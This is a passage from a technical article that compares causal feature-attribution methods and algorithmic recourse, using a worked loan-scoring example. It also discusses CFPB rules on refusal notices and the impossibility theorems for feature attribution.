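- X1 causes X2, as season causes temperature in a model of bike rentals.
- X2 causes X1, as season causes temperature in a model of hotel occupancy that uses only the season.
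- A hidden common cause affects both, such as a genetic predisposition to obesity and sleep apnoea.
- Each affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

Changing X1 changes the output only if X1 causes X2 or the two affect each other. In all four cases, the marginal value of X1 is zero and its conditional value is ½αβx₁. The causal Shapley value is ½αβx₁ in the two cases where X1 affects X2 and zero in the other two.

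The same comparison for the loan includes the three graphs from earlier and adds the case where salary and balance affect each other:

| Causal graph | Causal Shapley value of salary | Causal Shapley value of balance | Points gained by raising salary to the average | Points gained by raising balance to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary → balance | −26,250 | −13,750 | 37,500 | 25,000 |
| Balance → salary | −12,000 | −28,000 | 15,000 | 31,000 |
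| Common cause | −15,000 | −25,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Each affects the other | −23,250 | −16,750 | 37,500 | 31,000 |

The causal Shapley values equal the effects only for the common cause, where neither feature affects the other. In that row they also equal the marginal values, and in the last row they equal the conditional values. Heskes and colleagues prove that, in general, causal Shapley values reduce to marginal ones if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and to conditional ones if mutual influence produces all of it. Someone who uses either older method to guide an action has therefore assumed a causal graph, perhaps without knowing it.

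Their main experiment uses bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model on a time trend, two seasonal variables and four weather variables, and assumed that season affects weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, which is low for October but high for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature, so the two explanations are almost the same. The causal Shapley values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, which distinguishes the two days.

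Heskes and colleagues prefer the second explanation because people tend to judge a day against what is normal for the time of year. This is reasonable for explanations, but they did not test it on users, and nobody knows the correct attribution for these data. The example also has little to do with choosing an action, since nobody can change the season.

### Causes before effects

Averaging over orders in which weather enters before season may seem odd, because season comes first. In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which every known cause enters before its effects. These values use the conditional value function, but the causal one gives the same result for these orders if the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes.

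For the loan, only the order with salary first remains, so salary gets −37,500 and the balance gets −2,500. The value for salary now equals the effect of the raise. But the value for the balance is only a tenth of the effect of topping it up to the average, because it reflects only the 500 of the shortfall that comes from U2 rather than from the low salary. An applicant who used −2,500 to decide what to do would probably dismiss the deposit, even though it is enough to get the loan.

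In a linear model with a complete causal order, the asymmetric value of feature i is

tᵢ × (uᵢ − average of Uᵢ),

where tᵢ is the feature's total effect per unit and uᵢ is the person's noise term. For salary this is 2.5 × (−15,000) and for the balance it is 5 × (−500). The total effects are therefore in the attribution, but each comes multiplied by a distance that a chart would not normally show. Someone who knows the noise terms can divide by these distances and recover the 2.5 and the 5.

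Heskes and colleagues point out another problem, which arises when features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each gets a Shapley value of ¼ for an output of 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2 changes neither the data nor the effects of actions, but it changes the asymmetric values to 0 for X1 and ½ for X2, because X1 now always enters first. The symmetric causal values stay at ¼. In a linear model, the asymmetric values would not change either, because without a real effect between the features, each feature gets the same credit in every order.

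### Credit to arrows

Wang and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which both affect whether the pavement is wet. Asymmetric Shapley values give all the credit to the season, although turning off the sprinkler could change the prediction. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single set of feature scores can show both the influence from upstream and each feature's own effect. Their method, Shapley Flow, therefore scores the arrows in the graph instead of the features.

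Each arrow carries a value from a cause to its effect. At the start, all the arrows carry the baseline's values. Shapley Flow switches them to the person's values by following one path at a time from a source, a node with no arrows into it, to the output. It credits the resulting change in output to every arrow on that path and averages over the possible orders of the paths. The averaging is necessary for models that output 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, removing one of them changes nothing, so testing each arrow once would give neither input any credit.

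For the loan, the baseline is the average applicant, and the graph needs a node for U2. Without it, a salary of 75,000 would always produce a balance of 25,500, and nothing could explain this applicant's 25,000. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) makes the same point for causal models in general: to apply Shapley Flow, one has to add the noise variables as nodes. There are three paths:

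| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Salary → score | 1 × (−15,000) | −15,000 |
| Salary → balance → score | 5 × 0.3 × (−15,000) | −22,500 |
| U2 → balance → score | 5 × (−500) | −2,500 |

The arrow from balance to score lies on two of these paths, so it gets −22,500 − 2,500 = −25,000. Adding the values on the arrows that leave each feature gives −37,500 for salary and −25,000 for balance. These equal the effects of the two actions, but with the opposite sign.

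This works in any linear model because the paths into a feature together carry its whole distance from the baseline, and each unit of that distance changes the output by the feature's total effect. The feature scores no longer add up to −40,000, because the 22,500 counts toward both salary and the balance. But if a line across the graph separates the sources from the score, the values on the arrows it cuts add up to −40,000. Cutting the arrows next to the score gives the marginal values, −15,000 and −25,000, and cutting those next to the sources gives the asymmetric values, −37,500 and −2,500. Wang and colleagues use such cuts to explain that the older methods disagree because each treats a different part of the graph as the model.

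Shapley Flow was tested on random linear graphs with ten nodes and on a linear model of survival based on a US nutrition survey of 9,932 people. It made no error in direct or indirect effects. Marginal values were exact for direct effects but had a mean absolute error of 1.1 for indirect effects on the random graphs, as did asymmetric values. These results follow from the definitions, so the test confirms that the software works but doesn't show how well the method does on real problems.

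With a tree-based model of the same survey, Wang and colleagues found a person for whom a conditional attribution made greater age look protective. It gave age a value of −0.26, while the marginal value was 0.1 and the asymmetric value 0.16. Age looked protective because the person's blood magnesium level suggested someone older. When the true age was added to the calculation after the magnesium, the expected age fell, and so did the predicted risk. In the graph, age affects magnesium but magnesium doesn't affect age, so a method that follows the arrows cannot make this mistake. However, Wang and colleagues drew the graph themselves and call it an oversimplification.

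### The recursive Shapley value

Singal and Michailidis also score arrows, but they work from the sources towards the output. Their recursive Shapley value first divides the whole change in the output among the sources, using the ordinary Shapley formula. It then divides each source's share among its outgoing arrows with another Shapley calculation, based on how much the source would have received if some of those arrows had not passed on the change. The same step is repeated at each later node until the credit reaches the output. At every node between the sources and the output, incoming credit equals outgoing credit. Singal and Michailidis prove that this is the only way to score the arrows that satisfies four axioms, including this conservation of flow.

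In a linear model, the method gives each path the product of its coefficients and the change at its source, as in Sewall Wright's path rule. If salary is the only source and falls from 90,000 to 75,000, the expected score changes by −37,500, with −15,000 along the direct arrow and −22,500 through savings. The −2,500 from U2 is missing because the definition averages over the noise terms instead of changing them. Making U2 a second source restores it and gives the arrows the same scores as in Shapley Flow.

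The recursive Shapley value divides the whole effect between routes even in nonlinear models where the direct and indirect effects do not add up to it. In the earlier example with X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2, the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the total effect is 1, and the recursive Shapley value gives ½ to each route. It measures each route's effect both with and without the other route, whereas the standard direct effect is measured only without it. This division could help someone who wants to know, for example, how much of a difference in pay runs through education.

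For linear equations, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. For other equations, Singal and Michailidis estimate the values by simulation.

### DAG-SHAP

In DAG-SHAP, Sun and colleagues treat the arrows between features, and from features to the output, as the players in a Shapley calculation. Including an arrow means setting the value it carries to the person's own value while leaving the feature's other arrows unchanged. An arrow into a feature must be included before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

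In the loan example, including the arrow from salary to balance lowers the expected balance by 4,500, so that arrow gets −22,500. The arrow from salary to score gets −15,000. The expected balance is already 25,500 when the arrow from balance to score is included, so that arrow gets only −2,500. The attributions are therefore −37,500 for salary and −2,500 for balance, the same as the asymmetric values. Shapley Flow gave the arrow from balance to score −25,000, so even an arrow's attribution depends on the method.

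Sun and colleagues criticize Shapley Flow because its feature scores do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For someone choosing an action, however, both scores can be right because they do not have to add up to that difference. Sun and colleagues also object that Shapley Flow gives intermediate features no contribution of their own. This objection does not apply to Wang and colleagues' version, which adds a noise node to every feature.

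A similar disagreement concerns causal Shapley values. Sun and colleagues say that it makes no sense to set X2 to the person's value without first setting X1, because X2's value may result from X1. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain how the balance came to be 25,000. But an applicant who adds a deposit changes the balance without changing the salary, and the objection would rule out calculating the effect of that action.

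They do not claim to estimate effects. They give the example of a heart-attack model in which each unit of body mass index adds 1 percentage point to the risk on average, and each lost hour of sleep adds 2. For someone with an index of 30 instead of 25 and five hours of sleep instead of seven, the averages add up to an increase of 9 points, but the model predicts 11 because the two factors reinforce each other. An attribution has to divide all 11 points between the factors, for instance into 6.5 for body mass index and 4.5 for sleep. If this person slept two more hours, the risk would fall to whatever the model predicts for an index of 30 and seven hours of sleep, and that drop need not be 4.5 points.

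DAG-SHAP was tested on simulated data with four features and Y = X1·X3 + X2·X4, where X1 and X2 each affect both X3 and X4. The benchmark split X1 and X2 into several copies with one outgoing arrow each, then added up the copies' asymmetric values. For a neural network, the mean absolute error was 6.84 for DAG-SHAP, 19.80 for marginal values, 58.75 for causal Shapley values and 78.92 for asymmetric values. DAG-SHAP was also closest on census data and on a data set of young men's wages.

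These results are less impressive than they look. When every node has a single outgoing arrow, scoring arrows is equivalent to scoring features, so the benchmark is close to DAG-SHAP by construction. Sun and colleagues did not compare the scores with the effects of actions. They also left out the most similar methods, Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value, arguing that neither handles features with a contribution of their own.

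The experiments show that the method is practical for moderately large graphs. One explanation for a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows took 57.5 seconds, using 128 random orders on 128 parallel threads.

### Attributing the outcome

The methods so far explain the score. In 2022, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in *On measuring causal contributions via do-interventions*. These measure how much each feature contributes causally to a target that may come from an unknown or inaccessible process. Sun and colleagues describe the difference from causal Shapley values as a change of one symbol in the value function, from the model's output f(X) to the outcome Y:

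v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

For the loan, the result depends on why savings predict repayment. If savings protect the loan, the outcome follows the bank's formula apart from noise, and the do-Shapley values are the causal Shapley values, −26,250 for salary and −13,750 for the balance. If the balance is only a sign of thrift, setting it has no effect on the outcome. Setting the salary to 75,000 lowers the expected outcome from 15,000 to −22,500 whether or not someone also sets the balance, so salary gets −37,500 and the balance gets zero. Each value now equals the effect of setting that feature on the outcome, because only setting the salary now contributes the 22,500 that both actions could produce before.

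These two values add up to −37,500 instead of −40,000. The other 2,500 points are left out because they come from the applicant's slightly low thrift, of which the low U2 is a sign, and setting the salary and the balance does not change thrift. The do-Shapley values divide only what interventions on the features can produce, so they are more useful than the other Shapley values to a bank that wants to improve repayment. But when savings protect the loan, each do-Shapley value still falls 11,250 short of the feature's effect, just as each causal Shapley value does.

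Do-Shapley values are laborious to compute because the usual approach derives a formula for the effect of intervening on each possible subset of features, then estimates it from data. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) instead fits one causal model and uses it to estimate all of these effects. This avoids deriving the formulas, but every estimate then depends on the accuracy of the fitted model.

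### Causal integrated gradients

Michiels and colleagues wanted a method that could handle thousands of genes, for which Shapley calculations are too slow. Their causal integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the person's values, as ordinary integrated gradients do. But they divide each feature's change along that line into the part that its causes explain and the rest.

Write sⱼ for a function that predicts feature j from its causes, and hᵢ for the part of feature i that its own causes leave unexplained. The attribution of feature i is

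Rᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dhᵢ + Σⱼ ∫ (∂f/∂xⱼ)·(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

where the integrals run along the line and the sum covers the features that i affects directly. The first term is the direct part and the sum is the indirect part. For salary, they are −15,000 and 5 × 0.3 × (−15,000) = −22,500. Of the balance's fall of 5,000, salary explains 4,500, so the balance gets 5 × (−500) = −2,500. The method therefore agrees with the asymmetric values on the loan and has the same problem with the deposit.

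In longer chains, this formula misses part of a feature's effect because it follows only one arrow between features. In the earlier example with three features and the weights 1, 2 and −3, it gives feature 1 an attribution of 1.4 per unit, compared with a total effect of 0.8. The missing −0.6 comes from the path through feature 2 and then feature 3, and the formula assigns it to feature 2. A feature that affects the output only through a chain of two or more others gets an attribution of zero. Michiels and colleagues extend the formula to longer paths.

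In their simulation with a known causal model, a feature's true effect was the change in output when it was set to the case's value instead of the baseline value, while the other features without causes kept their values. Causal integrated gradients ranked the features most accurately overall, with causal Shapley values close behind, and took minutes to compute instead of hours. Both methods used the true structural equations, so the test measures how well they divide the credit when the causal knowledge is perfect.

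Rank correlation is also a lenient measure because it depends only on order. For the loan, the effects in this test are −37,500 and −25,000, but an attribution of −37,500 and −2,500 would still get a perfect score.

In simulated gene-expression data, the method was the most accurate at finding the transcription factors that drove the simulation. In the real cells exposed to interferon-β, the method used an approximate graph and ranked the transcription factors behind the response higher than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did. These results are encouraging for biologists who want a shortlist of genes to test. But a method that assigns credit to upstream genes tends to rank transcription factors higher, so the better ranking does not establish that the sizes of the attributions are right.

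### A model with an interaction

The linear loan makes several of these methods look interchangeable. They come apart as soon as features interact. Let X2 := X1 + U, let the model be X1·X2, and take a baseline where X1 and U are both 0. A person with X1 = 1 and U = 1 has X2 = 2, so the output is 2. The methods give X1 the following credit:

| Method | Credit to X1 |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 1 |
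| DAG-SHAP | 4/3 |
| Causal Shapley value | 3/2 |
| Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley value | 3/2 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 3/2 |

If this person's X1 returned to 0, X2 would fall to 1 and the output would fall from 2 to 0. None of the methods gives this loss of 2. The asymmetric value of 1 is the effect of raising X1 from 0 to 1 for someone at the baseline, whose U is 0. DAG-SHAP gives X1 a higher value because it also counts orders in which X2 has already reached 2 when X1 enters the model directly. The values of 3/2 are averages over different circumstances. All these calculations use the correct graph and equations, which are enough to calculate the loss of 2 directly.

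The table below compares what each method returns and what it requires besides the model and a baseline. For Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value, the loan figures are the credit that passes through each feature, with U2 as a source.

| Method | Causal knowledge required | Quantity returned | Loan values (salary, balance) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | Causal order, and whether common causes or mutual influence explain the remaining dependence | Average change in the expected score when someone sets the feature, over all orders | −26,250, −13,750 | Similar to conditional Shapley values; slow with many features |
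| Asymmetric Shapley values | Causal order | The same average, over orders with causes first | −37,500, −2,500 | Fewer orders, but still needs conditional distributions |
| Shapley Flow | Full graph, equations and noise terms | Credit for each arrow | −37,500, −25,000 | Sampling; 10,000 orders in the experiments |
| Recursive Shapley value | Full structural causal model | Credit for each arrow, passed down from the sources | −37,500, −25,000 | Very fast for linear equations; simulation otherwise |
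| DAG-SHAP | Full graph and the distribution of each feature given its causes | Credit for each arrow, summed by feature | −37,500, −2,500 | About a minute for 100 features on 128 threads |
| do-Shapley values | Graph that includes the outcome, with effects that the data can identify | Average change in the expected outcome | −26,250, −13,750 if savings protect the loan; −37,500, 0 if they only reveal thrift | A causal estimate for each set of features |
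| Causal integrated gradients | Full graph and a fitted function for each feature with causes; the model must be differentiable | Direct effect plus effects through one other feature, along a line from the baseline | −37,500, −2,500 | Minutes where causal Shapley values take hours |

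## How should an action be chosen when features affect one another?

Someone who knows the savings equation doesn't need an attribution to calculate how a raise or a deposit would change the score. But a refused applicant rarely gets such a calculation. The bank normally sends a short list of important features, and sometimes a counterfactual explanation, for instance that it would have approved the application if the salary had been 100,000.

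### What lenders tell refused applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees this rule. According to its guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the duty still applies, and the agency's April 2026 changes to the regulation concern other matters, such as how the law treats discrimination. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025, one of them about complex algorithms.

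The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, sets few requirements for the notice's content. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without saying it was too short. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants.

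In a linear model, this method is equivalent to the marginal Shapley value. Our applicant's notice would therefore list the balance (−25,000) before the salary (−15,000). The CFPB also accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed. In the Gaussian population used earlier, people who score exactly zero have an average salary of about 86,300 and an average balance of about 27,700. The applicant is about 13,700 points behind them on the balance and 11,300 on the salary, which gives the same order.

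A counterfactual explanation at least includes how much a feature would have to change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* treats principal reasons as closer to a justification of the decision, and counterfactuals as guidance for changing it. But both name features rather than actions, and a feature such as income can change through a new job, a raise or longer hours.

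The article's main example is a model that uses income and length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job resets a person's length of employment to zero, so the income given in the explanation may not be enough. Someone who waits for a raise also accumulates months of employment, and may need less than that amount.

Suppose the bank also gave 1,000 points for each month in the current job and lowered its constant so that our applicant still scored −25,000. The applicant has been in the job for 20 months and would lose those 20,000 points by changing employers. The new salary would then have to make up 45,000 points, which takes a raise of $18,000 at 2.5 points per dollar. Staying six more months would add 6,000 points, so a raise of $7,600 from the current employer would be enough. Which is better depends on how soon the applicant needs the loan and whether anyone is offering either raise.

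### When does following a counterfactual work?

The counterfactual is the nearest case with a different decision, and δ is the change from the applicant's features to the counterfactual's. Recourse methods commonly turn δ into advice to change each feature i by δᵢ. Some exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but they still treat the differences as actions to take.

A person might act only on the features that differ from the counterfactual case, meaning those where δᵢ is not zero. Karimi and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that this person is sure to reach the counterfactual case if and only if those features have no descendants (downstream features). As a corollary, acting on only these features always works when no feature affects any other.

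The proof uses the formula for updating downstream features, under which a feature that nobody acts on keeps its value as long as its causes keep theirs. If nothing lies downstream of the changed features, all other features stay the same and the person reaches the counterfactual exactly. Otherwise, the downstream features generally change because their causes have changed, and the person ends up with different feature values from the counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues set aside the exceptions. For example, if people saved more only once their salary passed certain thresholds, a small raise might leave their balance unchanged.

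Changing one feature's effects on other features matter only if the action does not also set those features. If a counterfactual specifies both a salary and a balance, and the applicant fixes both at those values, the causal effect of one on the other makes no difference.

In the loan example, the applicant can reach the counterfactual with a balance of 30,000 by making a deposit. A raise to 100,000 overshoots the other counterfactual because the balance rises too, though the applicant would still get the loan. An action that misses the counterfactual can therefore still lead to the desired decision, but the person can no longer count on it. The rice growers who move their paddy uphill, for example, may find the predicted yield unchanged.

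The advice could still work if the applicant held the downstream features fixed. To reach a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 25,000, the applicant would have to keep 7,500 of new savings out of the account. Karimi and colleagues point out that the search for the nearest counterfactual does not count this effort. The search measures the distance between two cases, and the balance is the same in both. Another option is to recommend changes only to features without descendants, but that would leave the deposit as the only recommendation and rule out a second job.

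### The cheapest set of interventions

Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of cases. Let h be the bank's decision, x the person's current features, and x_A the features after the person has carried out a set of interventions A. The problem is to find

A* = argmin cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where A must be feasible for this person and x_A must be a plausible case. To calculate x_A, they use a procedure from the causal-inference researcher Judea Pearl. The earlier calculation for a raise of 10,000 already followed its three steps:

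1. Abduction: infer the person's noise terms from what we know about them (here, a U2 of 2,500).
2. Action: replace the equations of the variables that the person acts on (here, X1 := 85,000).
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise terms (here, a balance of 28,000 and a score of 0).

The first step makes the advice specific to the applicant. Another applicant might also earn 75,000 but have a U2 of zero, and therefore a balance of 22,500 and a score of −37,500. A dollar of salary adds 2.5 points for both applicants, but a raise of 10,000 is too small for this one, who needs 15,000 to get the loan.

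The smallest raise that works is 10,000, but a deposit of 5,000 also works. To choose between them, Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data and take the smaller result. If salaries have a range of R1 and balances have a range of R2, the results are 10,000/R1 for the raise and 5,000/R2 for the deposit, so they choose the raise whenever R1 is more than twice R2. A search that ignores the savings equation calculates that a raise of 25,000 is needed, so it selects the raise only if R1 is more than five times R2.

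In the simulated data, the ordinary search selects the deposit and the causal search selects the raise. The raise is about half as large a change as the deposit, relative to how widely each feature varies, which implies that salaries ranged about four times as widely as balances.

That result depends heavily on the cost function. If we divide by the standard deviations used earlier, 20,000 and 10,000, the raise and the deposit have the same cost. Neither the range nor the standard deviation measures how hard it is for this applicant to find the money. Someone whose employer has frozen pay, for example, will find a deposit easier. *The Hidden Assumptions* raises this objection to all such distances, since the distribution of the training data does not make features comparable.

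Under any cost function, the lowest-cost set of interventions costs no more than a feasible action that is taken from a counterfactual and succeeds. Karimi and colleagues prove this in Proposition 4.1, and it holds because the search already includes that action as a candidate.

They also tried the method on a German data set of credit customers. They used four features and assumed that gender and age affect the size of the credit, which affects how long repayment takes. They fitted linear regressions to get the equations. Age could only increase, and the repayment period could change only as a result of other actions.

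The model classed one customer, a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, as risky. The ordinary method recommended waiting until he was 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 customers classed as risky, the ordinary recommendations required 39 per cent more effort on average with a logistic regression (± 24 points) and 65 per cent more with a decision tree (± 8 points).

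Karimi and colleagues computed the costs inside the causal model they had fitted, so by Proposition 4.1 the causal method could only do better or tie. The percentages are therefore estimates of how much lower a person's cost would be if that model were right, and no customer tried the advice. It is also odd to call waiting a year an action, since the man will turn 33 whatever he does.

Karimi and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs the whole causal model, including the equations. (An uncertain causal graph requires different methods.) They add that ordinary recourse also assumes a causal model, in which either the features are independent or holding them fixed takes no effort, and that its users may not realise this.

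### Replacing a value or adding to it

For a single deposit, it makes no difference whether we set the balance to 30,000 or add 5,000 to it, but it does when the applicant combines actions. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5,000, to a salary of 80,000, and also wants to top up the account. At that salary, the score reaches zero with a balance of 29,000.

If the intervention sets the balance to a fixed value, the savings equation no longer applies, and raising the balance from 25,000 to 29,000 takes a deposit of 4,000. If the intervention adds to the balance, the raise has already brought in 1,500, so a deposit of 2,500 is enough. The second case fits an applicant who keeps saving. But if the bank recommends 2,500 on that assumption and the applicant spends the extra pay, the balance reaches only 27,500, the score is −7,500, and the bank refuses again.

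The right description depends on the variable. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a diabetic patient who receives insulin. The dose adds to the insulin in the blood and cannot switch off the body's own regulation. A greenhouse for the rice, by contrast, replaces the temperature that the altitude would have produced. The causal graph doesn't show which description applies, so whoever sets up the search has to decide for each action.

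The graph also affects which features a person can change. A feature that people can't act on directly can change only if other features affect it. For example, people can't set their credit score, but it may rise when they earn or save more. A search that treated the score as fixed would miss part of the benefit of a raise.

This scheme does not fit a common kind of action, such as taking a new job, which changes income and length of employment at the same time without either change causing the other. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one variable per intervention, and leave actions like this to later work. In the example with 1,000 points a month, one could handle a job change by setting both the salary and the months of employment in the second step. Someone would then have to write a list of real actions, such as "take this job", for the search to run over.

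### What attributions can hide even without downstream features

If the features were independent, an attribution would be a nearly safe guide for a linear model. An applicant who knows that the balance has an attribution of −25,000 and is $5,000 below average can divide the attribution by that difference to recover the 5 points per dollar. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this fails for more flexible models. Their theorems concern how the program responds when one input changes and the others stay fixed, so they apply whether or not the features affect one another.

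Some attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the usual, marginal form of SHAP, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

For a model of this kind, the balance's attribution must equal the applicant's points for the balance minus the baseline's average points for it. The attribution depends on the function's values at the applicant's balance and at the baseline balances, but not on whether the function rises or falls near the applicant's balance.

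Suppose the baseline is a single person with the average salary and balance. Bank A gives 5 points for every dollar in the account. Bank B subtracts 5 points for every dollar between 24,000 and 26,000, then adds 7.5 for every dollar from 26,000 to 30,000. Both banks give the applicant 25,000 fewer points for the balance than they give the baseline person, so the balance's attribution is −25,000 at each. If the applicant deposits 1,000, the score rises by 5,000 at bank A and falls by 5,000 at bank B.

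Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs. Choose any behaviour of the model near the person's value and any number for the attribution, and there is a model that has both. This requires two assumptions:

- The feature can vary in an interval around the person's value, and the baseline includes cases outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as chosen near the person and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

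The main theorem puts the result in terms of a test. A user looks at the attributions and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only the attributions,

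specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives ½ for both, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better advice than a coin flip on whether to raise or lower a feature.

This is a worst-case result. A trained network is not an arbitrary member of its class, so the models people use might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. One is a calculation for curves of the form a·x² − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For a person at x = 1 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in about 31 per cent of these models.

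The other is a set of experiments on five data tables and three image collections. For each data set, the experiments used ten neural networks and tested whether the output rose or fell as one feature moved by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction about as well as chance in almost all cases. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

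The test was somewhat unfair to SHAP. It assumed that an attribution above a threshold meant the output rises with the feature, and it used the same threshold for everyone. With the threshold at zero, the applicant's −25,000 would count as advice to withdraw money, even though a deposit helps under the bank's linear formula. In any linear model, the attribution of a feature below its average has the opposite sign from the feature's slope. This probably explains why integrated gradients did better when the baseline had the minimum value of every feature, because then nobody is below the baseline. People do misread attributions this way, so the experiments are still relevant, but they are weaker evidence of what a careful reader could learn from an attribution.

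The theorem also does not apply to gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. When features are dependent, it does not cover conditional or causal Shapley values either, because these let the points for salary affect the attribution of the balance and so are not linear in the sense the theorem requires. This is not a reason to use them, since neither gives the effect of an action.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. This can take many runs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting that a 5 per cent change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. An applicant with a specific plan needs only one run, but the inputs have to include the changes the plan would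 cause in other features. For a raise of 10,000, a run that left the balance unchanged would return −15,000 instead of 0.

### Counting the actions that work

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turn such runs into an explanation that looks like an ordinary list of features. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to it that lead to the desired decision. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose it.

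Linked features enter through an extra term. If v is the change that the person makes, the new case is

x′ = x + v + z(v),

where z(v) is the resulting change in the other features. For instance, someone who adds three years to the history of a bank account also gets three years older. The program collects every case that a person can reach by acting on one feature, including these side effects, and runs the model on all of them or on a random sample.

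For our applicant, suppose the feasible raises run from 5,000 to 30,000 in steps of 5,000, and the feasible deposits from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000. Six of the ten deposits are large enough, so the balance scores 0.6. If z(v) includes the savings equation, five of the six raises succeed and salary scores 0.83. Without it, only the two largest raises succeed and salary scores 0.33. So leaving out the savings equation reverses the order of the two features, as it does in the marginal Shapley values. Cheon and colleagues used only indisputable links in their main experiments, such as the one between time and age, but a link like the savings equation has to come from someone who knows it.

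The scores also depend on which changes count as feasible. Cheon and colleagues suggest one can set loose limits, such as an income of up to a billion. With that limit, nearly every allowed raise would get the loan, so salary would score almost 1, even for someone with no prospect of earning another 10,000.

They compared their scores with SHAP and LIME on three public data sets about consumer credit. For every refused person, each of the standard methods listed its four top features, and Cheon and colleagues checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. A variant of SHAP left out the features that nobody can change. The results for logistic regression were:

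| Data set | Refused people whom a change to one feature could help | LIME lists with such a feature | SHAP lists with such a feature | SHAP lists, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit (1,000) | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| GiveMeCredit (120,268) | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the HELOC data, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists contained no feature that would help if changed on its own. This figure overstates SHAP's failure, because no single-feature change could have helped 59 per cent of these people. Among the rest, SHAP listed a helpful feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than a fifth. SHAP did worse on the German data, where it listed no helpful feature for anyone, although a single change could have helped almost three quarters of the people. Lists built from responsiveness scores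 contain only features that can help on their own, but this is true by definition.

Leaving out unchangeable features is a common remedy, and the last column shows that it helps but is not enough. A changeable feature can still be useless to a particular person. In the HELOC data, 22.2 per cent of refused people could not get approved through any combination of feasible changes.

Even when changing a feature can get someone approved, they may need to be told how far and in which direction to change it. In a further experiment with a tree-based model, one person was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to 66 per cent, but not if they reduced it to 55. Another person had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change in income that would get them approved was a decrease of at least 581. Given a list that only named "income", this person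 would try to earn more.

Responsiveness scores miss actions that work only in combination. Suppose our applicant can get a raise of at most 5,000 and deposit at most 3,000. The raise alone adds 12,500 points and the deposit alone adds 15,000. Neither is enough, so both features score zero. Together they add 27,500, and the bank grants the loan. In the HELOC data, 36.8 per cent of refused people needed to change two or more features. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning such people that single changes won't work, whereas searching for the set of interventions that takes the least effort would find the combination.

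They also suggest withholding explanations from people whose decision cannot change, and using responsiveness scores in place of SHAP to comply with the rules. A US lender probably could not do either. The CFPB's official interpretation does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason, even one the applicant cannot change. The reasons must also be factors that the system scored, so if the bank's model used only the balance, the notice could not give salary as a reason, however much a raise would help. A lender that wants to help refused applicants would have to send advice alongside the reasons, stating the action and the amount.

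## Where does the causal knowledge come from, and what if it is wrong?

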